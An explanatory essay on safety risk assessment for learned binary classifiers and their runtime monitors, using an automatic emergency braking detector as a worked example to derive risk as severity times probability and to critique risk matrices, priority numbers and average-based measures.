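# Risk as Severity Times Probability of Failure for Learned Binary Classifiers and Their Monitors

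## Learned classifiers and monitors in safety-critical systems

In safety engineering, a system's risk combines the severity and probability of each possible failure. Engineers now have to assess this risk for systems with components that learned their behaviour from data, such as a neural network that detects obstacles through a car's camera. These components make mistakes, so designers often add a monitor that checks them while the system runs. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) derived a formula for the combined risk of a learned component and its monitor in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*. They used it to choose settings for an obstacle detector and a monitor that share one small computer, and present it as "valid for any binary classification task", meaning any task with a yes-or-no answer.

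*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines a system as safety-critical if its failure can harm people or the environment or cause substantial economic loss. Examples include medical robots, aircraft autopilots and automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. In 2024, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, issued a rule requiring light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking that also works for pedestrians. The rule gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply, but *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration have put that deadline in doubt.

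### Why engineers test instead of proving

For a simple program, an engineer can specify what counts as a correct output for every input and prove that the program always produces one. For example, a sorting program must return exactly the items it was given, in order, and one proof covers every possible list.

A learning-enabled component is a system component whose behaviour comes from training on data. Designers usually use one because nobody knows how to write the rule they need, such as a rule for detecting a pedestrian in an image from its pixel values. The training examples take the place of the specification. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) points out that no one can collect an example for every possible input, so a specification made of data always has gaps. Safety in those gaps depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an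 input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs.

Researchers can still prove that a network's answer will not change as long as the total alteration to the pixels stays below a set size. This property is narrow, and the methods scale poorly. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, note that the methods handle only a limited number of neurons or a limited number of varying inputs, while modern networks have millions or billions of neurons. Verification of ordinary software also becomes difficult at several thousand lines of code, so the difference is partly one of degree. It is also one of kind, because an assessor of conventional software can at least entertain the possibility that it has no faults, while failures in a learned component are, as Bensalem and colleagues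 put it, too easy to find. Engineers therefore rely on testing instead, which gives an estimated error rate.

### The four outcomes of a braking decision

A binary classifier outputs 1 or 0 for each input. In the braking system of Yuhas and Easwaran, the input is an image from a forward-facing camera. A network draws boxes around the vehicles and pedestrians it detects and gives each box a confidence score. If any box scores above a threshold, the output is 1 ("brake"); otherwise it is 0 ("do nothing").

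This is a simplification, since a car that braked for every visible vehicle would be impractical. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a more realistic system called SMIRK, a pedestrian braking demonstrator that runs in a simulator. The output is still yes or no, but the requirements on the camera network apply once radar has found an object less than four seconds from collision.

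A hazard is either present or absent, and the classifier outputs either 1 or 0, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows how often each occurs in 10,000 images, using invented figures. Hazards are present in 1% of images (the hazard rate, h = 0.01). The classifier misses 5% of hazards (the miss rate, m = 0.05) and raises a false alarm on 1% of the images without a hazard (the false alarm rate, a = 0.01).

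| | Answer 1: brake | Answer 0: do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present (100 images) | Correct detection (true positive): 95 | Miss (false negative): 5 |
| No hazard (9,900 images) | False alarm (false positive): 99 | Correct 0 (true negative): 9,801 |

Yuhas and Easwaran add a fifth possibility, that the classifier does not finish before its deadline. They count that as no braking.

This classifier's accuracy, its share of correct answers, is 98.96%. A classifier that answered 0 to every image would have a higher accuracy, 99%, but would never brake for a person. When hazards are rare, accuracy mostly measures performance on images of empty road. Training can make this problem worse. The National Academies explain that statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by accepting more mistakes on rare cases in return for fewer on common ones. Yuhas and Easwaran found that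 a low confidence threshold gave the fewest missed hazards and the highest threshold gave the fewest false alarms, so no single threshold minimized both.

The five misses in the table also give two quite different probabilities. Divided by the 100 images that contain a hazard, they give 0.05, the miss rate m. This is a conditional probability: the chance of a miss given that a hazard is present. Divided by all 10,000 images, they give 0.0005, a joint probability: the chance that a hazard is present *and* the classifier misses it. The hazard rate connects them:

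P(hazard and miss) = P(hazard) × P(miss | hazard) = h × m = 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

where the vertical bar stands for "given". The names are a trap. "False negative rate" ordinarily means the conditional figure, but Yuhas and Easwaran define a modified false negative rate with all the images in the denominator, which makes it joint. Anyone who mistakes one for the other in this example is wrong by a factor of 100. The joint figure also depends on how often hazards occur in the test data, and Yuhas and Easwaran took theirs from a simulated town to which they had added extra vehicles and pedestrians.

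### Monitors and unfamiliar inputs

A monitor checks the classifier's input, internal values or output, and can raise a flag. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they look for. Operating-domain monitors check that the system is in the conditions its designers specified. In the paper's case study, a network finds runways in images taken during landing, and the monitor compares the aircraft's position and tilt with permitted ranges. Out-of-distribution detectors look for inputs unlike the training data. Out-of-model-scope monitors, as the paper calls them, look for signs that the network has got a particular input wrong.

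The rationale for out-of-distribution detectors is that networks tend to do well on data similar to their training data and worse on other data, so an unfamiliar input is a warning sign. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) defines an out-of-distribution input as one drawn from a distribution that is not identical to the training distribution, but notes that the notion is not well defined in machine learning. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difficulty in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by brightening a set of photographs in steps. At the first step, their network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. Most of its answers were still right, so it is unclear whether the brightened photographs should count as out of distribution. Yuhas and Easwaran had to set a similar threshold for rain, and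 chose the level at which their obstacle detector began to get worse.

Even with an agreed boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a detector that flags the unfamiliar ones can raise needless flags when the network is right and miss errors the network makes on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues measured this mismatch by simulating a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which used the known labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. They tested it on 54 combinations of data and network. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object the network had not been trained to name, the detector still let through more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were distorted or deliberately manipulated versions of familiar ones.

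Many real detectors rely on the classifier's internal features or its uncertainty, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measures how unfamiliar an input is. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate them, so it may confidently label an airplane as a cat or dog if the airplane shares some of those features. When they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a standard detector based on feature distance scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

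In the runway experiment of Dario and colleagues, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the ordinary test images, by a strict standard for the position of the box. A simple out-of-distribution detector, which checked image properties such as brightness and saturation, correctly flagged 4.1% of all images and needlessly flagged 15.0%. It therefore flagged about 20% of the images that the network got wrong (4.1 / 20.2) and about 19% of those it got right (15.0 / 79.8), so it was barely better than chance at detecting errors on that test set. The out-of-model-scope monitor flagged about the same share of the images that the network got wrong, but only about 8% of those it got right. In heavy artificial fog, the out-of-distribution detector flagged nearly every image, as it should have, although the network was still right on 71% of them.

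Two conditional probabilities describe a monitor of a binary classifier. The catch rate, c, is the probability that the monitor flags an input on which the classifier misses a hazard. The false flag rate, d, is the probability that it flags an input on which the classifier correctly outputs 0. The monitor in the invented braking example, with c = 0.6 and d = 0.02, distinguishes mistakes from correct outputs far better than the runway monitor does. The comparison is loose because Dario and colleagues counted every kind of mistake together and every test image contained a runway.

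How the system responds to a flag is a separate design choice. In Yuhas and Easwaran's design, a flag makes the car brake. In SMIRK, the detector is meant to prevent "ghost braking", so when an input is unfamiliar, the system rejects the supposed pedestrian and the car drives on.

### Error, failure and harm

A classifier can give a wrong answer without causing an accident. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the usual vocabulary. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, though many errors do not.

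Suppose the classifier wrongly answers 0 when a pedestrian is ahead. If the monitor flags the image and the car brakes, the braking system as a whole has still worked correctly. If the monitor does not flag it, the system has failed. Yuhas and Easwaran consider two kinds of system failure, whereas misses and false alarms are classifier errors. In a *missed hazard* (their E0), a hazard is present and the system does not act. In an *unneeded action* (their E1), no hazard is present and the system acts. The distinction between system failures and classifier errors matters most for unneeded actions, because the monitor can cause one by flagging an image that the classifier got right.

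Whether an error causes harm also depends on things outside the system, such as whether the driver can intervene. Borg and colleagues judged that a missed pedestrian carries a high risk of death, but that the driver can often prevent it by braking. They rated ghost braking, in which the car brakes when there is no hazard, as somewhat less severe, though still potentially fatal, and almost impossible for the driver to counteract.

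An error may also not become a failure if the system soon gets another chance to classify correctly. SMIRK processes ten images a second, so a pedestrian missed in one image will probably still be there in the next. One of its requirements therefore allows occasional misses. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image (20%).

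### Per decision and per hour

All the probabilities so far are per decision. Safety standards often use rates per hour instead, and the right measure depends on how often the system is needed. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that a fault in a safety function that is idle most of the time can stay hidden and do no damage until a demand arrives, so the relevant measure is the probability that the function is in a failed state at that moment. When the function operates frequently or continuously, a fault may lead directly to a hazardous event, so the relevant measure is how often it fails. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, suggests one demand a year as the dividing line. According to a white paper from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the related standard IEC 61511 uses average probability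 of failure on demand for rarely used functions and average probability of failure per hour for continuous ones.

Emergency braking fits neither description neatly. A miss can do damage only when there is something to hit, so the miss rate m resembles a probability of failure on demand. An unneeded action can happen on an empty road, without any demand, so a rate per hour is a more natural measure for it. Bensalem and colleagues equate a classifier's overall error rate in use with the probability of failure on a random demand in IEC 61508, but they count every input as a demand. In the braking example, the overall error rate is 1.04%, and 99 of the 104 errors are false alarms.

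Yuhas and Easwaran's system makes a decision every 250 milliseconds, or 14,400 an hour. Multiplying that by the joint probability of 0.0005 per decision gives 7.2 missed images per hour of driving for the classifier alone. This doesn't tell us how many pedestrians were missed, because consecutive images show nearly the same scene. Seven missed images in an hour could be seven pedestrians, each missed for a quarter of a second and then detected, or one pedestrian missed for almost two seconds.

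## Risk as severity times probability

An error rate counts a missed pedestrian and a needless stop as one error each. Risk, as safety engineers usually define it, weights each failure by how bad its consequences are. Yuhas and Easwaran write it as a sum over all the hazardous events that can occur:

R = Σ P(Eᵢ) × S(Eᵢ)

P(Eᵢ) is the probability of the event Eᵢ, and S(Eᵢ) is its severity, a number that measures how bad its consequences are. For the braking system, the sum has two terms, one for missed hazards and one for unneeded actions.

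The idea is much older than learned components. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (Eisenberg and Alderson, 2026) starts from Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk as what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Eisenberg and Alderson argue that to tell which of two systems is riskier, an analyst also has to treat the likelihoods as probabilities and put the consequences on a single numerical scale. It makes sense to multiply each probability by its consequence and add the results only after both steps.

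### Expected loss

Suppose each decision has a loss of S(Eᵢ) if the event Eᵢ happens and zero if nothing goes wrong. Over a very large number of decisions, Eᵢ happens in a fraction P(Eᵢ) of them, so it adds P(Eᵢ) × S(Eᵢ) to the average loss. The sum R is therefore the average loss per decision, which statisticians call the expected loss.

The invented braking figures show this. In 10,000 images, the classifier without a monitor misses 5 hazards and raises 99 false alarms. If a missed hazard has a severity of 1,000 (S0) and an unneeded action has a severity of 1 (S1), the total loss is 5 × 1,000 + 99 × 1 = 5,099, or 0.5099 per image. The formula gives the same answer:

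R = 0.0005 × 1,000 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.5099

No single image ever costs 0.5099. The figure is an average, in whatever unit the severities use.

The terms can be added even when the events are not independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. However, the separate losses must sum to the total loss. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, therefore requires that no loss be counted twice. If a braking fault and a steering fault together kill one pedestrian, an analyst who lists the death under both faults has counted two deaths.

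### Risk and reliability

Reliability analysis measures only how likely a system is to fail. In the braking example, false alarms make up 95% of the classifier's failures, but misses make up 98% of the risk. Halving the false alarms would therefore cut the failure rate by almost half and the risk by about 1%, while halving the misses would cut the failure rate by about 2% and the risk by almost half.

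In an example from Eisenberg and Alderson, the two measures favour opposite designs. A community power grid has a 10% chance of a moderate blackout, which leaves 15 megawatt-hours of demand unserved, and a 1% chance of a severe one, which leaves 1,000 megawatt-hours unserved. The operator can eliminate only one.

| | Expected unserved energy (MWh) | Probability of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 11.5 | 0.11 |
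| Eliminate the moderate blackout | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| Eliminate the severe blackout | 1.5 | 0.10 |

An operator who wants the fewest blackouts eliminates the moderate one, and an operator who wants the lowest expected loss eliminates the severe one. The two would agree if the loss from the severe blackout were only 100 megawatt-hours, because eliminating the moderate one would then be better on both measures. They would also agree if the threshold for failure were raised from the table's 10 megawatt-hours to above 15. The moderate blackout would then no longer count, and eliminating the severe one would be better on both measures.

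### Scores that resemble risk

Engineers often have no probabilities or losses to multiply, so they use scores. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a product can fail and scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect in advance. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and works first on the failure with the highest number.

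The scores are only ranks, although their product looks like severity times probability with an extra factor. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains the difference using a standard classification of scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order (places in a race). An interval scale also has meaningful differences (temperature in degrees Celsius). A ratio scale has a true zero as well, so one value can be twice another (weight or probability). Multiplication makes sense only on a ratio scale. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* gives the example of a doctor who scores patients' improvement from 1 to 5, where a 4 is better than a 2 but not necessarily twice as good.

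Multiplying ranks can put failures in the wrong order. Suppose each step up a five-point severity scale means a loss ten times as large, from 1 to 10,000, and each step up a five-point occurrence scale means a probability ten times as large, from 0.00001 to 0.1. Take two invented failures of a car:

| | Loss | Probability | Severity rank | Occurrence rank | Product of ranks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
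| Brakes fail on a hill | 10,000 | 0.00001 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Car stops with a jolt | 10 | 0.001 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.01 |

Multiplying the ranks puts the jolt first, although the brake failure has ten times the expected loss. This happens because a step from rank 1 to rank 2 doubles the product, while a step from rank 4 to rank 5 raises it by only a quarter, even though both steps represent the same tenfold change.

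Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, gives an example from the car industry's scoring manual in which two failures each affect about one vehicle in three. The first makes the vehicle unsafe without warning and has a moderately high chance of being found before production. The second spoils the vehicle's fit and finish and cannot be found at the design stage. Multiplying the scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection gives 360 for both (10 × 9 × 4 and 4 × 9 × 10). Wheeler also points out that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products, so many unlike problems tie.

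His alternative is to sort failures by severity first, then by occurrence, then by detection. This avoids arithmetic on ranks, but it means that no difference in probability can outweigh a difference in severity. On the invented scales, a loss of 10,000 with a probability of 0.00001 would come before a loss of 1,000 with a probability of 0.1, although its expected loss is a thousand times smaller.

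AI evaluation also uses multiplied scores. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) list 57 ways a test of language models can mislead the people who rely on it. Experts give each a severity between 0 and 1, which is multiplied by a likelihood that starts at 1 and falls as the test's developers add safeguards. For example, the risk score for a failure of severity 0.8 drops from 0.8 to 0.24 when a safeguard cuts its likelihood by 70%. The severities come from four verbal levels, ranging from "marginally degraded" to "catastrophic", so the numbers only look like a ratio scale. Because the levels are evenly spaced, the worst possible failure weighs only four times as much as one at the top of the mildest level. In the braking example, a missed hazard weighs a thousand times as much as an unneeded action.

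### Matrices and integrity levels

A risk matrix replaces the multiplication with a grid. An assessor picks a category for likelihood and one for severity, and the cell where they meet gives the level of risk. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) apply a five-by-five matrix from aviation to an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. Likelihood runs from A (frequent) to E (extremely improbable), and severity from 5 (minimal) to 1 (catastrophic). Running off the side of the runway is initially rated 4A, a medium risk. Safeguards such as runtime monitoring and emergency braking reduce it to 4D, a low risk.

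A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells an example with two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and one that spills 10 pounds once a week. On a US military matrix, both arguably count as frequent, but the weekly leak gets the higher rating because each small spill has negligible severity. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the weekly leak. Krisper adds that matrices can do worse than random choice when severity and likelihood tend to move in opposite directions, as they often do in safety-critical systems, because designers work hardest to make the worst failures rare. A matrix is still a reasonable way to sort hazards when nobody can estimate severity or likelihood well, but its cells cannot be added up into a total risk.

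ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses ranks differently. According to Krisper, an assessor ranks each hazardous situation for severity, exposure (how often or for how long drivers are in that situation) and controllability (how well people can avoid the harm). The assessor then adds the ranks, and the total gives an automotive safety integrity level, of which D is the strictest.

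Adding is more defensible than multiplying here, because Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic. If each step on every scale stands for the same factor, adding ranks amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them. For the invented car failures, the ranks add up to 6 for the brake failure and 5 for the jolt, which is the right order. The result is still coarse, because two situations with the same three ranks can differ almost a thousandfold if each rank covers a tenfold range. Small changes in judgement also matter, because moving a borderline case from level D to level C can halve the development effort. Krisper notes that exposure, for example, can mean either frequency or duration, and that switching between them can change the rank.

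The integrity level sets how demanding the component's development has to be, given how bad a failure could be. None of the three ranks is the probability that the component fails, so the level is closer to a target for P(Eᵢ) than to a measure of risk. Yuhas and Easwaran cite ISO 26262 for the general idea of combining severity with probability, but their sum requires severities on a ratio scale and actual probabilities.

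### Choosing the severity number

A ratio scale for severity needs a true zero. Here zero means no failure, because the formula sums only over failures. Ratios between severities must also be meaningful. Setting S0 to 1,000 and S1 to 1 treats one missed hazard as being as bad as a thousand unneeded actions. Doubling both severities would double every design's risk without changing their ranking, so only the ratio of S0 to S1 matters when comparing designs.

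People disagree about whether such a ratio is legitimate when one of the harms is a death. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, put safety consequences, economic losses and damage to reputation on one financial scale. Srivastava refuses to add non-monetary harms to financial ones by putting a price on them. He calculates an expected loss only for harms with a natural unit, such as money, hours of outage or people affected. For the rest, he suggests reporting the probability that the harm reaches a stated level. This avoids setting a price that people could dispute, but it leaves the designer of a braking system with two numbers and no rule for trading one against the other, even though the designer makes that trade whenever they change a confidence threshold.

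A single failure can also have many outcomes. A pedestrian the classifier misses may die, be injured, or be unharmed because the driver brakes. Littlewood and Rushby define risk as the rate or probability of a failure times the severity of its worst consequences. This definition never understates the expected loss, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate how often each outcome occurs. Denney and Pai similarly hold that a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, always concerns a design that accounts for the worst credible effects.

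The disadvantage is that very different failures can have the same worst case. Ghost braking, as Borg and colleagues judged, can be fatal too. If the worst case of both failures is one death, then both severities are 1,000 and the risk becomes:

R = 0.0005 × 1,000 + 0.0099 × 1,000 = 10.4

False alarms now make up 95% of the total, so the designer would concentrate on preventing them, even if only one unneeded stop in many thousands injures anyone. A severity of 1 for an unneeded action makes sense only as an average over its outcomes, and that average is the right number for comparing designs by expected loss. Worst-case severity gives an upper limit on the risk, and comparing two upper limits doesn't show which risk is larger.

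### When failures cluster in the worst situations

An average severity can also mislead, depending on which cases go into the average. Suppose half of all hazards occur when the car is driving slowly and half when it is driving fast. A miss has a severity of 100 at low speed and 1,900 at high speed. The classifier misses 1% of hazards at low speed and 9% at high speed, which is plausible because a fast car has to detect a pedestrian from farther away, where the person covers fewer pixels. Over all hazards, the average severity is 1,000 and the miss rate is 5%, as in the running example.

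Multiplying the averages gives the same risk from missed hazards as before:

0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.5

Working out each speed separately gives:

0.01 × (0.5 × 0.01 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.09 × 1,900) = 0.86

The true risk is 72% higher because nine out of ten misses happen at high speed. The average hazard has a severity of 1,000, but the average miss has a severity of 1,720. If the two miss rates were swapped, so that most misses happened at low speed, the hazards and the overall miss rate would stay the same, but the true risk would be only 0.14, about a sixth as high.

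The expected loss equals the average severity times the probability of failure, plus the covariance between severity and failure, which measures how much they rise and fall together. The covariance is zero when failures are equally likely in mild and dangerous situations, positive when they are more likely in dangerous ones, and negative when they are more likely in mild ones.

One correction is to average the severity over failures only, which would make S0 equal to 1,720. This gives the right risk for this classifier but may not for another. Suppose a redesigned classifier misses 0.1% of hazards at low speed and 9.5% at high speed. Its overall miss rate is slightly lower, at 4.8%, so if S0 stays at 1,720, its risk appears to fall from 0.86 to 0.83. But its true risk rises to 0.90, because it misses more hazards at high speed, where misses do the most damage.

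Yuhas and Easwaran state that design choices can change an event's probability but not its severity. This is true of a sufficiently specific event, such as missing a pedestrian at a given speed, but not generally of "a missed hazard", which covers many situations. The design affects which of those situations the misses occur in, and so can change their severity. An analyst can account for this in the general formula by treating misses at low and high speed as separate events with separate severities, but each event then needs its own probability, estimated from fewer test cases.

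Littlewood and Rushby describe a real failure of this kind, although they use it to make a different point. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The roll rates were real, so this was a false alarm, but the automatic reset that followed blanked the pilots' main instruments for a while, when they needed them most. A brief reset would probably have mattered much less in level flight, but the aircraft would not have rolled fast enough then to cause one.

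### From failure to harm

The severity of a miss depends partly on how often a miss leads to harm at all. Srivastava makes this a separate step. For a particular kind of failure in a particular system, the expected loss is

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure) × average severity given failure and harm

where all three factors depend on how the system is set up. In the two-speed example, the probability of a miss is 0.0005 per image. Suppose the driver prevents nine out of ten collisions after a miss, so that the probability of harm is 0.1, and the average harm has a severity of 17,200. The product is 0.0005 × 0.1 × 17,200 = 0.86, as before. The earlier severity of 1,720 was the last two factors multiplied together.

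Separating the factors shows what each safeguard does. A better classifier lowers the probability of failure. A warning that gets more drivers to brake in time lowers the probability of harm after a failure. Halving that probability would reduce the risk to 0.43 without any change to the classifier. Lower speeds could make the remaining collisions less severe. Each factor also needs its own kind of evidence. Srivastava asks for failure tests under a stated range of operating conditions, tests of the safeguards after a failure, and evidence about actual consequences.

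The conditions after each vertical bar matter for the same reason as in the two-speed example. An earlier version of the chain, by Srivastava and Sah, used the average severity of harm without also conditioning on the failure, and assumed that the probability of failure did not depend on the level of automation. The version in R-BED drops that assumption and conditions every factor on the system being assessed. The equation then follows from the rules of probability and needs no experimental support, but Srivastava describes the wider method as empirically unvalidated and illustrates it with an invented AI agent that issues refunds.

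The equation covers only harm that follows a failure. R-BED accounts separately for harm from misuse and for harm from a system that works exactly as intended, such as when a car brakes correctly for a pedestrian and is hit from behind.

### The objection from rare catastrophes

Under expected loss, a small, common loss and a huge, rare one count equally if severity times probability is the same for both. In *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vasiliuk (2025) objects to managing the risk from unfamiliar inputs this way, because an average does not account for the potential impact of rare, serious events, and a single incident can be enough to undermine trust in a model.

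Part of the objection applies to estimates of the average, not to the average itself. A true expected loss includes every catastrophe at its full severity. In the first power grid example, the severe blackout has a 1% chance and accounts for 10 of the 11.5 megawatt-hours. But random testing is unlikely to reveal a very rare failure, even one severe enough to dominate the expected loss, as *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) explains. A failure that occurs once in a million decisions has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100,000 random tests. Analysts may also leave rare events out on purpose. In another of Eisenberg and Alderson's power grid examples, the severe blackout has a probability of 0.001. Ignoring events that rare lowers the calculated risk from 3.5 to 2.5 megawatt-hours without making the grid any safer.

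The rest of the objection would apply even if the estimates were perfect. A system that loses 1,000 in one of every 2,000 decisions has the same expected loss, 0.5 per decision, as a system that loses 1,000,000 in one of every 2,000,000. Many people would still prefer the first system, because its losses are small enough to recover from and frequent enough to learn from.

Vasiliuk's proposal is to consider the expected maximum risk over a limited number of samples. A simple way to calculate something similar is to take the largest single loss in a run of n decisions and average it over many such runs. If a system has one possible loss s, with probability p in each independent decision, the result is

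expected maximum = s × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

For a single decision, this measure is the expected loss, which is 0.5 for both systems. Over an hour of 14,400 decisions, it is about 999 for the system with common losses and about 7,170 for the system with rare ones. Over a thousand hours, it is 1,000 for the system with common losses and about 999,000 for the system with rare ones. Vasiliuk stresses the number of samples a model processes, as well as the share of unfamiliar ones, because a catastrophe that is very unlikely in one decision can be nearly certain over the life of a fleet.

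One weakness of the measure is that it ignores repetition. A system that causes one death in a year has the same maximum as one that causes fifty separate deaths. The measure also doesn't always make unfamiliar inputs the priority. Vasiliuk found that errors on familiar inputs often dominated the overall risk on popular computer vision benchmarks, and he recommends reducing those errors once a model handles unfamiliar inputs well enough.

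Another reply is to keep the expected loss and add a limit that no design may exceed. Aviation does this with a target level of safety, the highest acceptable probability of an unwanted outcome. Denney and Pai's example is one runway overrun per million taxi operations. A designer then looks for the lowest expected loss among the designs that meet the target, and lower losses elsewhere can't justify missing it.

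Failures that could cause the loss of an aircraft are limited to one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby reproduce a derivation of this number. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each, 100 different failures could cause its loss. If each of these occurs at a rate of one per billion flight hours, the fleet can expect about one such failure in its whole life.

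The derivation also shows that the same hourly limit allows more accidents in a larger fleet. A million cars driven for 300 hours a year cover 300 million hours. If each car had 100 possible types of catastrophic failure, each occurring at the aviation limit, the fleet would have about 30 catastrophes a year. A tolerable rate for cars must therefore be based on the number of accidents that society will accept across all of them.

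A designer can instead give severe outcomes extra weight within the sum, for example by raising every severity to the power of 1.2 before multiplying. The system with common losses then scores about 2 and the one with rare losses about 8, so the second now rates as riskier. The result is no longer an expected loss in the original unit. The exponent expresses how much worse the designer thinks one large disaster is than many small ones with the same total loss, and engineering facts don't determine it.

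Financial risk managers use a related measure called expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst share of cases. Expected shortfall over the worst 0.01% of decisions is 1,000 for the system with common losses and 5,000 for the system with rare ones. Over the worst 0.1%, it is 500 for both, so whether the measure distinguishes the two systems depends on the cut-off.

Srivastava allows such measures only where there is a defensible distribution of losses, which is rarely available for catastrophes that have not yet happened. Where there is none, he asks for a stress scenario, which is a severe but plausible event described in detail without a probability. For a braking system, this could be a software update that makes every car in a fleet miss pedestrians in heavy rain. The manufacturer would have to show how quickly it would notice the problem, how it would stop the cars from relying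 on the system, and how many people could be hurt in the meantime. Under R-BED's rules, the manufacturer could not offer a low expected loss instead.

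## The risk of a classifier with a monitor

The probabilities of a missed hazard and an unneeded action depend on the error rates of the classifier and of its monitor, if it has one.

### The classifier alone

Without a monitor, the car brakes exactly when the classifier outputs 1. For a missed hazard, a hazard has to be present (probability h) and the classifier has to output 0 when it is (probability m). For an unneeded action, there has to be no hazard (probability 1 − h) and the classifier has to output 1 anyway (probability a). Weighting the two failures by their severities gives

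R = S0 × h × m + S1 × (1 − h) × a

For the running example, this gives the same risk as before, 0.5099.

The formula also applies to tasks other than braking. NIST (2024), the US standards institute, uses it to score systems that decide whether a particular person is speaking in a recording. The person's presence takes the place of the hazard. NIST gives both errors a weight of 1 and scores each system twice, assuming first that the person is present in 1% of recordings and then in 0.5%.

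NIST also divides each score by the score of the best policy that ignores the recording, which is either always answering yes or always answering no. In the braking example, never braking has a risk of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, and braking at every image has a risk of 1 × 0.99 = 0.99. The classifier's risk of 0.5099 is about half that of a car that brakes constantly, which is a poor result for a classifier with an accuracy of 98.96%. A severity of 1 may be a fair average for an occasional needless stop, but a car that stopped at every image would be useless, and the formula has no additional term for that.

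### Adding the monitor

Suppose the car now brakes if the classifier outputs 1 or the monitor raises a flag. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses the same rule for unstaffed freight trains. One channel looks for obstacles with a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. The train treats the track as blocked if either channel reports an obstacle.

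Under this rule, a flag matters only when the classifier outputs 0, because the car brakes anyway when it outputs 1. That leaves six cases. The table shows how often each occurs in 10,000 images of the running example, where the monitor flags 60% of misses (c = 0.6) and 2% of correct 0s (d = 0.02).

| Hazard | Classifier | Monitor | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | Either | 95 | Correct braking |
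| Present | 0 | Flag | 3 | Correct braking |
| Present | 0 | No flag | 2 | Missed hazard |
| Absent | 1 | Either | 99 | Unneeded action |
| Absent | 0 | Flag | 196 | Unneeded action |
| Absent | 0 | No flag | 9,605 | Correct driving |

There is only one way to miss a hazard. A hazard is present, the classifier outputs 0 and the monitor does not flag the image:

P(missed hazard) = h × m × (1 − c) = 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0002

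There are two ways to brake without need. Either the classifier raises a false alarm, or it correctly outputs 0 and the monitor flags the image. No image can fall into both groups, so the probabilities add:

P(unneeded action) = (1 − h) × [a + (1 − a) × d] = 0.99 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.0295

The risk of the whole system is therefore

R = S0 × h × m × (1 − c) + S1 × (1 − h) × [a + (1 − a) × d]

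which comes to 0.2 + 0.0295 = 0.2295 in the example. The monitor has cut the risk by 55%, from 0.5099. It has also nearly tripled the number of failures, from 104 to 297 in 10,000 images, because it prevents three missed hazards and causes 196 unneeded stops.

This formula does not assume that the classifier and the monitor fail independently. It uses only the multiplication rule of probability, which holds for any three events:

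P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

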